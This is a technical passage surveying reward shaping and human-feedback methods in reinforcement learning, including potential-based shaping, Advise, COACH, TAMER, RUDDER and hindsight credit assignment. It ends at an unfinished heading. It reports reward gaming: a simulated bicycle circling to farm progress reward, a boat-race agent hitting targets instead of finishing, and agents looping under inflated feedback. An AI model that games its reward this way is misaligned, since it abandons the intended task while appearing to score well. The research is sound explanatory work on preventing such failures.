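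In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem with a simulated bicycle. According to Bahrpeyma, they rewarded progress toward a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving. Part of every circle brings the bicycle closer to the goal, so if riding away is not penalized, each lap yields a net gain in reward, which makes it a positive circuit.

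Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a later case in which an agent in a boat race kept hitting special targets along the track because that earned more reward than finishing. In *Reward Shaping in Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao (2021) warns more generally that a bonus at every step may distract the agent from its true goal.

An obvious way to fix the bicycle problem is to penalize the agent for riding away from the goal by as much as it earned for riding closer. The theorem below makes this idea precise.

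### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of bonus that cannot change which policies are best. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up the rewards of a run that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. With the bonus, the return is

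G′ = [R₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[R₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[R₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂), and with every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, what remains is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The term Φ(s₀) depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. The shaped optimal Q(s, a) equals the original optimal Q(s, a) minus Φ(s), so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount.

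The agent can still earn a positive bonus on a single step, or on several steps in a row, but it can't make a net gain by looping. Bahrpeyma also states the converse, which Ng and his colleagues proved. A bonus that depends only on the transition and is safe for any dynamics and any task reward must have this form, apart from harmless rescalings of the reward. A designer who knows more about the task can sometimes use other forms safely.

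Tasks that end need one more condition, because γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose the row has a trapdoor beside cell 1 that ends the run with no task reward, and the designer has given it a potential of 1. Jumping in leaves 0.9 × 1 uncancelled, for a shaped return of 0.9 − Φ(cell 1). Walking to cell 6, which has a potential of 0, gives only 0.656 − Φ(cell 1), so the agent will jump. The standard solution is to set Φ to zero in every state that ends a run. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that violating this condition changes the solution the agent learns. When a program learns the potential from data, the programmer has to set it to zero in those states explicitly.

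In 2003 Eric Wiewiora showed how little such a bonus adds to the learner. Take the error that Q-learning corrects after a step, include the bonus, and rearrange:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The right-hand side is the error without any bonus for a learner whose estimates are all higher by Φ(s). So if the potential is fixed, a learner that receives the bonus and starts with estimates of zero makes the same corrections as one that gets no bonus but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), so both pick the same actions under any rule that depends only on the differences between action values.

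This equivalence applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, but neural networks can behave differently. Bahrpeyma reports that Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

The theorem also does not guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. A potential that is highest far from the goal still leaves the best policy unchanged, but it gives the agent a bad first guess that it must unlearn. In 2003, Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong gave one account of when shaping helps. They measured the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, and showed that a short horizon can keep learning time down even when the whole task is large.

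### When the potential is the optimal value

One candidate for the best possible potential Φ is the optimal state value. In the row of cells, this value rises from 0.656 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 5, and is 0 in cell 6, where the run ends.

Going right from cell 3 has no task reward, and its bonus is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Going right from cell 5 earns the task reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 1, which is again 0. Every correct move scores zero. Going left from cell k, for k of at least 2, scores

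0.9 × 0.9^(6−k) − 0.9^(5−k) = −0.19 × 0.9^(5−k)

The score for going left is −0.19 in cell 5, −0.154 in cell 3, and −0.066 in cell 1, where the agent stays put when it tries to go left. These scores equal the advantages of going left under the best policy.

The match holds in general. If Φ = V, the shaped reward is R + γV(s′) − V(s). The expected value of R + γV(s′) is Q(s, a), so the expected shaped reward is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage A(s, a). If V is the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward for each action is its optimal advantage.

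A myopic learner can now do the whole task just by choosing the action with the best immediate score, because that action is correct in every cell. A far-sighted learner reaches the same answer for any discount factor, since acting correctly throughout totals zero and any mistake makes the total negative. If both learners start with estimates of zero and always take the action with the highest estimate, each will go left at most once per cell.

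If a teacher's numbers equal optimal advantages, then, the designer can treat them as values or as rewards with the same result. The choice can matter when the numbers differ from optimal advantages, and a myopic learner tolerates these errors much better. Suppose the teacher marks every move 0.2 too high. Right still ranks above left in every cell, so a myopic learner acts perfectly. A learner that adds up the marks with γ = 0.9 prefers stepping back and forth between cells 5 and 4 forever, which has a return of 1, to finishing from cell 5, which earns only 0.2.

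The ideal potential requires knowing the optimal value of every state, but a designer who knows that has already solved the task and has little need of a learner. In practice, designers set the potential from rough guesses or update it to match the agent's own value estimates as they improve.

### Why human feedback is rarely a potential difference

The row has ten moves for a person to judge, two in each of the five cells where the agent can act. A potential has only five free numbers, because its value at cell 6 must be zero. So once the person has scored the five moves to the right, those scores determine the only scores the theorem allows for the moves to the left.

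Suppose the person gives +1 for every move to the right. For the last move, from state 5 to state 6, γΦ(6) − Φ(5) must equal 1. Since Φ(6) is 0, Φ(5) is −1. The other values of Φ can be found by working backward from state 5.

| Cell | Potential that makes "right" score +1 | Score this requires for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −0.71 |
| 4 | −1.9 | −0.54 |
| 3 | −2.71 | −0.39 |
| 2 | −3.44 | −0.25 |
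| 1 | −4.10 | +0.41 |

A sensible teacher would not arrive at these numbers, because following them would mean criticising the agent more mildly the further it is from the goal and, in cell 1, praising it for pushing against the wall. The problem is worse in tasks with more actions, because each extra action adds another judgement to every state without adding any freedom.

People also break the pattern in how often they approve and disapprove. Without discounting, a potential difference adds up to zero around any loop, so approvals and disapprovals would have to balance exactly. But the kitchen participants approved more than twice as often as they disapproved, and Cobot's users stopped responding once they were happy. Xiao therefore treats potentials and human feedback as separate sources of advice, and turns to a human operator when the available knowledge doesn't come as a potential.

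His system for the second case, FRESH, adds the feedback without converting it to a potential. An operator reviews recorded play and marks actions, and sometimes states, as good or bad. A neural network extends those marks to new situations, and the program turns its output into a bonus on top of the game's own reward. In the Atari game Bowling, FRESH scored higher than leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms and a human expert, and in Skiing it matched the expert. The theorem identifies which bonuses are safe in every task, but other bonuses can still work well in a particular game.

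In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to get the guarantee for arbitrary advice. They let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, and had a second learner work it out during training, using the negative of the person's feedback h as its reward. Once that learner settles, its estimates satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −h(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state and action)

Rearranging this shows that the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), which is a potential difference, equals the person's feedback h(s, a) on average.

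If the settled bonus equals the raw feedback, the guarantee must fail, because the agent is maximising the same total as if a programmer had added the feedback to the task reward. With the single +1 in cell 3, the agent would go back and forth between cells 3 and 4 as before. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later traced the flaw to the term left over from the telescoping sum. With an ordinary potential, that term is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state, but here it is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and can change which one is best. Harutyunyan and colleagues had started Φ at zero so that the leftover term would vanish, but Φ has moved away from zero by the time the agent makes most of its choices.

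In the repair that Behboudian and colleagues proposed, the agent learns its action values from the task reward alone. The learned potential only influences which action the agent picks, with a weight that falls to zero over time. Bahrpeyma lists their work among methods that recover the original task's solution in the limit. He also notes that action-dependent potentials must alter the choice of action, not the reward, to remain safe. The repair, which counts as policy shaping under Najar and Chetouani's classification, protects the task by no longer treating the person's numbers as rewards.

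### Guarantees when the signal changes during training

A person who watches an agent keeps adding judgements, and a system that models the person keeps revising its model. Any potential built from that model will change too. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a changing potential can still be safe if the program pairs the versions correctly:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_old is the version in use when the agent leaves s, and Φ_new is the version in use when it reaches s′. On the next step, Φ_new becomes the old version and the program subtracts the number it just added, so the sum telescopes as before.

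The pairing can easily break if the potential changes between the agent's arrival and departure. Suppose the agent arrives in cell 4 when its potential is 0, and an approval raises that potential to 1 before the agent leaves. If the program uses the new value for the departure, it deducts 1 for a bonus it never gave. Deep reinforcement learning systems run into this problem when they store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling a stored step. If the program updates the arrival term but keeps the old departure term, the guarantee no longer holds. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, each version of the potential preserves the guarantee by itself, but the learner faces a new problem every time the potential changes, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner adapts.

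Grant Forbes and colleagues developed several safe bonuses that need not start out as potential differences. They designed them for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In one method, the program can add any bonus as long as it takes all of it back before the run ends, adjusting for the discount. At γ = 0.9, if the program adds +1 for an approval and takes it back two steps later, it must subtract 1/0.81, or about 1.23, which is worth exactly 1 at the time of the approval. This method applies only to tasks that end. A 2025 version drops that restriction by correcting the bonus with the agent's own value estimates, so that an action that is worse for the task never looks better than the best one. Its guarantee depends on training settling on a stable policy. Either method could in principle use human approval as its bonus.

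Another result, from Aly Lidayan and colleagues in 2025, covers a potential that depends on everything that has happened so far. If the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal. A human teacher could easily fail to meet the second condition. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, which would lower the potential of states that had once earned praise.

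Whether these guarantees apply to the original task depends on what makes the potential change. Bahrpeyma finds that they do apply if the potential follows a fixed timetable, since it is enough to treat time as part of the state. If the potential depends on the learner's current policy, the guarantees hold at most for a much larger problem whose states include the learner itself, and he warns against claiming them for the original task. Human feedback often depends on the policy in this way. For example, a teacher may praise a clumsy move from a beginner but ignore the same move from an expert.

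## The view that a human signal judges the current policy

A learner that stores values or adds up rewards has to treat a change in the teacher's standards as noise. The change becomes informative if feedback is read as a judgement that the action was right, or better than the agent's usual behaviour, rather than as a measure of the action's value.

Teachers have an easier task if their feedback is treated as a judgement of the current policy rather than as a reward. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out that if feedback is used as a reward, the penalty for an action that causes a problem must outweigh all the later praise for limiting the damage. Otherwise, the agent would gain reward by causing problems and then fixing them. A person who only judges actions doesn't have to balance penalties against later praise. They think judgements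 in dancing refer to actions almost by definition, since every routine may end in the same position and only the steps matter.

There is also no natural way to convert "yes, that's right" into points in a game. When Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested reward shaping for comparison in *Policy Shaping* (2013), they had to choose the conversion by hand. They used 100 points per judgement in Pac-Man but only 1 in Frogger, because any larger value sent the Frogger agent into endless loops.

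The Advise algorithm treats human feedback as comparing an action with the best one available, while COACH, introduced in 2017, treats it as comparing the action with what the agent usually does.

### Advise: approvals as evidence

Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer but that the agent receives the correct label only with probability C. An optimal action therefore gets "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C, and the probabilities are reversed for any other action. Each label is independent evidence.

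Suppose an action has collected m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is not, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ. When both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(optimal) = Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ / [Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ + (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ]

Dividing top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ leaves only the difference Δ = m − n:

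P(optimal) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each further net approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here.

| Net approvals (Δ) | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

A learner that averages feedback gets the same estimate, +1, from one approval as from five. Advise treats five approvals as much stronger evidence than one, but not as a sign that the action is more valuable.

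The formula treats each action separately, so several actions in a state can be optimal. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one is. The probability of an action is then proportional to

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

In cell 3 of the six-cell row, suppose "right" has two net approvals and "left" has one net disapproval. At C = 0.8, the weights are 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for right and 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05 for left, so the probability of right is 0.985. The disapproval of left has the same effect as a third approval of right would.

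Advise then combines this distribution with what the agent has learned from the task reward. The agent uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. It samples from those ranges many times and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives a second estimate of the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

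Suppose some unlucky runs have left the agent with a probability of only 0.3 for moving right, and the teacher has approved right twice and said nothing about left. Multiplying the agent's probabilities by those from the feedback gives 0.3 × 0.94 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 for left, which rescale to 0.87 and 0.13. In a cell that nobody has judged, the feedback distribution is even and leaves the agent's policy unchanged. A single mistaken label does limited harm because at C = 0.8 it shifts the odds by a factor of four, which experience can outweigh.

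Griffith and colleagues ran all their tests with a simulated teacher, on a five-by-five Pac-Man board and a four-by-four Frogger board. A person marked the optimal action in every state beforehand, and the program withheld or corrupted labels at chosen rates. This let them study what happens when the designer gets C wrong. When the true C was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned little faster than one without a teacher. An agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed 0.8, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can in general lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. They left reaction time to future work, so they applied each label to the action just taken.

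Cederborg and colleagues later tried the algorithm with 26 human teachers, setting C to 0.7. The teachers watched recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after every move, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using those judgements. Its average score on one board was 462, compared with 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with none. On the other board, the scores were 413, 372 and 354, in the same order.

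The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. The simulated teacher was based on one winning strategy and penalized any departure from it, whereas people may have accepted several ways of winning. If so, assuming one optimal action per state had limited performance in the earlier simulations. But the recordings were the same for everyone and didn't change as the agent learned, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept to the same standard while watching an agent improve.

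Advise depends on a teacher who knows what to do. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list this as the main requirement of policy shaping. They recommend policy shaping for tasks with conflicting objectives, where saying whether behaviour is correct may be easier than expressing the trade-offs as rewards. The original version of Advise counts labels separately for each state, which doesn't help a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from the labels. In simulation, it on average matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

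### COACH: the teacher as critic

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) starts from algorithms that adjust a policy directly. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy. After taking action a in state s, such an algorithm makes the change

Δθ = α × ∇log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

The middle factor is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable, and Q(s, a) sets how far to move. As in REINFORCE, an update pushes up the probability of even a poor action if its Q is positive, but by less than for a good action.

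The algorithm can subtract any number from Q as long as that number is the same for every action in the state. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so pushing all the actions equally has no effect on average. Subtracting V(s) turns Q into the advantage:

Δθ = α × ∇log π(a|s) × A(s, a)

Actions that are better than the policy's average now become more probable, and the others become less so. In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor and a second component, the critic, estimates the advantage from rewards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, removed the critic and put the person's feedback f in its place:

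Δθ = α × ∇log π(a|s) × f

If f equals the advantage, this rule has the standard guarantee that the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. A teacher would need to look inside the agent to know its policy exactly, but in practice people estimate it by watching. MacGlashan and colleagues chose the advantage because participants in one of their experiments judged the same action differently depending on how the learner had behaved before.

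The rule tolerates some teacher errors that ruin a learner trained to add up rewards. If the teacher marks every move 0.2 too high, the extra 0.2 cancels on average because it is the same for every action.

Feedback used this way is slow to correct an agent that has settled on the wrong action. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predicted that the factor ∇log π would weaken feedback when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, an agent might have one adjustable number per cell, a learning rate of 1, and a 99% preference for going left. The first disapproval of a left move changes that number by only 0.01. If the agent keeps going left, the teacher needs about a hundred disapprovals to bring the preference down to 50%. A rule that subtracted 1 from the number each time would need five.

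### Feedback on a sequence of actions

People react late and don't judge every step, so the working version, Real-time COACH, adds two mechanisms. It assigns each signal to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of the directions that would make recent actions more probable:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

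The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record of past actions fades. At λ = 0, feedback affects a single action. At λ = 0.95, with a decision every 33 milliseconds, an action's share of the feedback halves in just under half a second. At λ = 0.9999, halving takes almost four minutes, so one signal can reinforce a whole performance.

With an eligibility trace, COACH adds up feedback over time. An action receives the feedback given for it, plus λ times the next feedback, λ² times the one after, and so on. These are the weights of a return, with λ as the discount factor. Adding up feedback this way is harmless if the feedback is a true advantage, because later advantages average to zero under the current policy. But if the teacher marks every move 0.2 too high, the surplus accumulates and can again make looping more attractive than finishing.

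MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a grid of eight cells by five, where the direct route to the goal ran through cells the agent had to avoid. A program supplied the feedback in three forms. When the feedback was the task's own rewards, Q-learning did well, TAMER could fail, and COACH did poorly at λ = 0 but learned reasonably at λ = 0.9. When the program approved each correct action, Q-learning fell into loops, while TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs showed no improvement in 100 episodes.

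That last figure is weaker evidence against TAMER than it looks. The update rule given for TAMER in this test adds α × f to the old estimate, which produces a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's learner moves its estimate toward f to predict the next judgement. The two rules respond differently to feedback that changes over time.

### Training a robot with a ball as a lure

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller that gave +1, −1 or +4. The +4 button used the four-minute trace.

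COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes. Three were following a pink ball, hiding from it, and keeping a set distance from it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with a cylinder, and then put out both objects so that the robot would go back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

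TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario to show why. They praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once for this, it drove forward.

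TAMER had added the rapid praise together, so its estimate for staying still was high. A single +1 was well below that estimate and lowered it until driving forward ranked higher. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more probable. This is the clearest case in the study for treating praise as a direction rather than an amount, since the trainer obviously didn't mean that staying still was worse than before.

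The rest of the comparison is harder to interpret. It was qualitative, and the only trainer had helped to design COACH. TAMER failed with the lure because it can't credit feedback to a long series of actions, a limitation that depends on the trace and not on what the feedback means. The experiment also didn't test the prediction by Najar and colleagues, because the robot ran a variant of COACH that adjusts its action preferences directly, without the factor that worried them.

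### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced the linear policy with a neural network and trained it from screen images in the game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, an autoencoder had already learned to compress the images. Two trainers taught an agent to walk to a gold block and, separately, to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback signals, but both trainers had co-written the paper, and they had slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

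The linear version of COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action whatever feedback it received, much as Najar and colleagues later predicted. Deep COACH avoids this with an entropy bonus, an extra term that keeps the action probabilities close to even, so a few signals can change what the agent does. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour visibly changed, and it kept stopping when patrolling.

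The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and almost none by the end of the patrol task. To get more out of each signal, the system stored it with up to ten of the preceding steps and kept learning from these recordings.

### Three kinds of feedback, one algorithm

A designer can't know in advance which kind of feedback a person will give, so Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether COACH would work with any of three kinds. The teacher might give the immediate task reward, the advantage, or a score of 1 for each action that matches the intended policy and 0 otherwise.

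They found that the original algorithm ignores the task's discount factor, γ. If one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and another gives 10 at once, the first is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH chooses the first regardless, because it behaves as if γ were 1. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began, and uses a trace that doesn't fade.

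When the feedback is the immediate reward, E-COACH credits each action with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. On average this sum equals Q(s, a), so E-COACH makes the same expected update as REINFORCE and shares its guarantee of reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the policy could still improve. When the feedback is the advantage, every term in the sum after the first averages to zero, which leaves A(s, a) and gives the same result.

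For feedback of 1 and 0, Shah and colleagues argue that an agent matching the intended policy forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and that any departure loses one of those terms. This proof holds only if the run never ends. In the row of six cells, finishing from cell 5 earns a single 1. Repeatedly stepping back to cell 4 and returning earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a discounted total of 4.74 at γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises this total will never finish unless the teacher keeps giving 1s after it arrives.

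The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid, with ten agents of each kind and 150 episodes per agent. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards, because it is myopic and a teacher who gives immediate rewards doesn't look ahead either. It also had difficulty with advantages. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER has done well with advantage feedback in other experiments, and cite the 2017 study. In that study, the typical TAMER run caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but more than a quarter of the runs never improved. Q-learning also coped much better with advantages in 2021 than in 2017. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, these grid-world experiments are weak evidence about which algorithm would suit a human teacher.

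### When old praise misleads

An action's advantage changes as the agent learns. Once the agent always takes one action in a state, V(s) equals that action's Q-value, so its advantage is zero however good it is. MacGlashan and colleagues use a state with three actions to show that a teacher whose feedback is the advantage will praise a mediocre action early and punish it later. For example, the actions could have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with the agent already acting perfectly everywhere else.

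| The agent's usual action | Feedback for the best action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | +0.8 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Middle | +0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Best | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Every row ranks the actions correctly, so a myopic learner could choose the best action from any single row. As Shah and colleagues note, TAMER should be able to follow advantage feedback if it keeps its estimates up to date. Problems arise when a learner combines feedback from different rows. A beginner tries the middle action, gets +0.7, and adopts it. Later it tries the best action, but the teacher now compares that with the middle action and gives only +0.1. A learner that stores both numbers will conclude that the middle action is much better.

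TAMER is unlikely to recover from this without help. The correct feedback for the middle action is now zero, which a teacher would naturally express by staying silent, but TAMER doesn't update on silence, so the +0.7 stays. Deep TAMER is even more vulnerable to this problem because it stores its feedback and keeps relearning from it. Advise has the same weakness if teachers say "right" when they mean "better than before". Ten early approvals of the middle action would take ten disapprovals to cancel, and the teacher can't give them once the agent has moved on to another action.

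COACH handles this case because it uses each signal once and then discards it. When the agent has settled on the middle action, the trainer stops praising that action, but the best action still earns +0.1 each time the agent tries it. The policy therefore moves slowly toward the best action.

Deep COACH gives up part of this protection by storing feedback. To correct for the feedback's age, Arumugam and colleagues multiply its effect by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent took the middle action with probability 0.4 when the teacher praised it, and now takes it with probability 0.8, the old praise counts double. If the probability has fallen to 0.1, the praise counts a quarter as much. The correction accounts for how often the agent would now take the action, but not for the teacher having judged it against a worse policy. It therefore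 strengthens outdated praise while the agent still relies on the mediocre action, and weakens the praise only after the agent has mostly stopped taking that action.

Letting stored feedback expire would remove outdated praise from any of these systems. But satisfied teachers tend to stop giving feedback, so a learner that depends on stored judgements could also lose correct ones and have nothing to replace them with.

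## The view that outcome rewards suffice

An agent that learns only from outcomes doesn't need a teacher to keep watching. Reaching cell 6 earns the same reward on the thousandth run as on the first, even if an observer's expectations have changed. If an algorithm can work out from that reward which moves led to it, the designer can leave out intermediate judgements.

One reason to want outcome rewards to suffice is the time human feedback would take. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek's language model R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. A person who spent one minute judging each answer would need about 44 years of full-time work, and a single answer could run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

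Human judgement can also hold a learner back. In Tetris, several algorithms that learned without a trainer eventually played far better than the TAMER agents. DeepSeek's researchers put no constraints on how R1-Zero reasoned because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. (That freedom is also the main safety worry about outcome rewards.) Any score for intermediate steps also gives the agent a way to earn reward without succeeding, as happened with the bicycle that rode in circles.

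### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces let one success change many estimates at once. The program keeps a number e, the trace, for every state and action. Taking an action adds 1 to its trace, and at each step the program multiplies all the older traces by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Q-learning then uses its usual error δ, the target minus the latest estimate, to correct every estimate in proportion to its trace:

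Q ← Q + α × δ × e, for every state and action

Suppose the agent moves straight right along the row of six cells, with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and all estimates at zero. The first four steps produce no error. The last step produces an error of 1, and the traces carry it back to the start.

| Cell | Q(right) after one success, no traces | With traces, λ = 0.9 | With traces, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
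| 4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.656 |

At λ = 1, a single straight run gives every cell its correct value. At λ = 0.9, the estimate for cell 1 reaches 0.43 on the first run and 0.62 on the second. Without traces, it stays at zero until the fifth run.

The method needs no extra data and hardly any extra computation, but it assigns credit purely by recency. If the agent goes right, left, and then right five times, the wasted move to the left gets a credit of 0.81⁵, or 0.35. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) accept time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but argue that an algorithm could learn something better. In the task with the key and the door, if the agent wanders for a hundred steps after picking up the key, the method gives that action less than a billionth of the credit at these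 settings. Setting γ and λ to 1 stops the credit from fading, but then every irrelevant step gets as much credit as picking up the key.

### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) assigns credit by prediction instead of recency. It trains a neural network with a memory on finished runs. At each step, the network predicts the final return from everything that has happened so far, and the change in its prediction becomes the reward for that step.

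For example, suppose the agent reaches the goal in 10% of all runs, but in 60% of the runs where it picks up the key. The prediction starts at 0.1, jumps to 0.6 when the agent picks up the key, stays at 0.6 while the agent wanders, and rises to 1 as the agent reaches the goal. The agent earns 0.5 for picking up the key, nothing for wandering, and 0.4 for the final approach. With the initial 0.1, these rewards add up to the original reward of 1. A correction at the end of each run cancels any prediction error, so the total never changes and the same policies remain optimal.

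If the predictions are exact, the future rewards after any action average zero. The average reward for an action then equals its Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so a myopic learner can rank the actions correctly. Value shaping relies on a person to give a signal with this property, and RUDDER is meant to compute one. But the Q-values are those of the policy that produced the runs, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves.

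Arjona-Medina and colleagues built small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, the agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two mattered. Going up then right lost the agent 50 points immediately but earned it 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earned 50 immediately. Their method, RUDDER, learned the task much faster than eligibility traces or potential-based shaping did, and its lead grew as the delay got longer.

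The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, sped up learning in 32 games and slowed it in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. But each agent trained on 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. Deep TAMER, using a person's feedback, had passed its trainers' own Bowling scores in seven minutes.

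RUDDER needs finished runs with different returns, since a network trained only on failures will predict failure at every step. The RUDDER paper also reports that the method has trouble with very long sequences, can create spurious rewards, and may not help when rewards aren't delayed.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more likely an action was in the runs that led to it. They measure this with a ratio:

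relevance = P(action | state, outcome) / π(action | state)

Suppose an agent next to the key picks it up one time in ten. It reaches the goal half the time with the key and never without it, so one run in 20 succeeds. The agent picks up the key in every successful run, so the relevance of picking it up is 1/0.1, or 10. A turn that is equally common in successful runs and in all runs has a relevance of 1.

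When the only reward R comes at the end and γ is 1, the advantage of an action is the average of (relevance − 1) × R over all runs. For picking up the key, this is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, which matches Q − V calculated directly (0.5 − 0.05). The irrelevant turn has an advantage of zero. Leaving the key behind has a relevance of 0 and an advantage of −0.05, so the agent can also learn from a successful run about an action it didn't take.

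The hindsight method also helps estimate the value of shortcuts that the agent rarely takes. In one experiment, every state in a chain offered a direct jump to the goal, but the agent usually took the long way. The method still estimated the jump's value accurately because it could use data from the times the agent reached the goal by the longer route.

Nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so the program has to learn them by predicting which action the agent took, given a state and a later outcome. After a single success, the data link every action in that run to the goal, whether it mattered or not. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested only very small tasks and left larger ones to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses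 further practical problems in estimating the ratio.

### Group-relative training of language models

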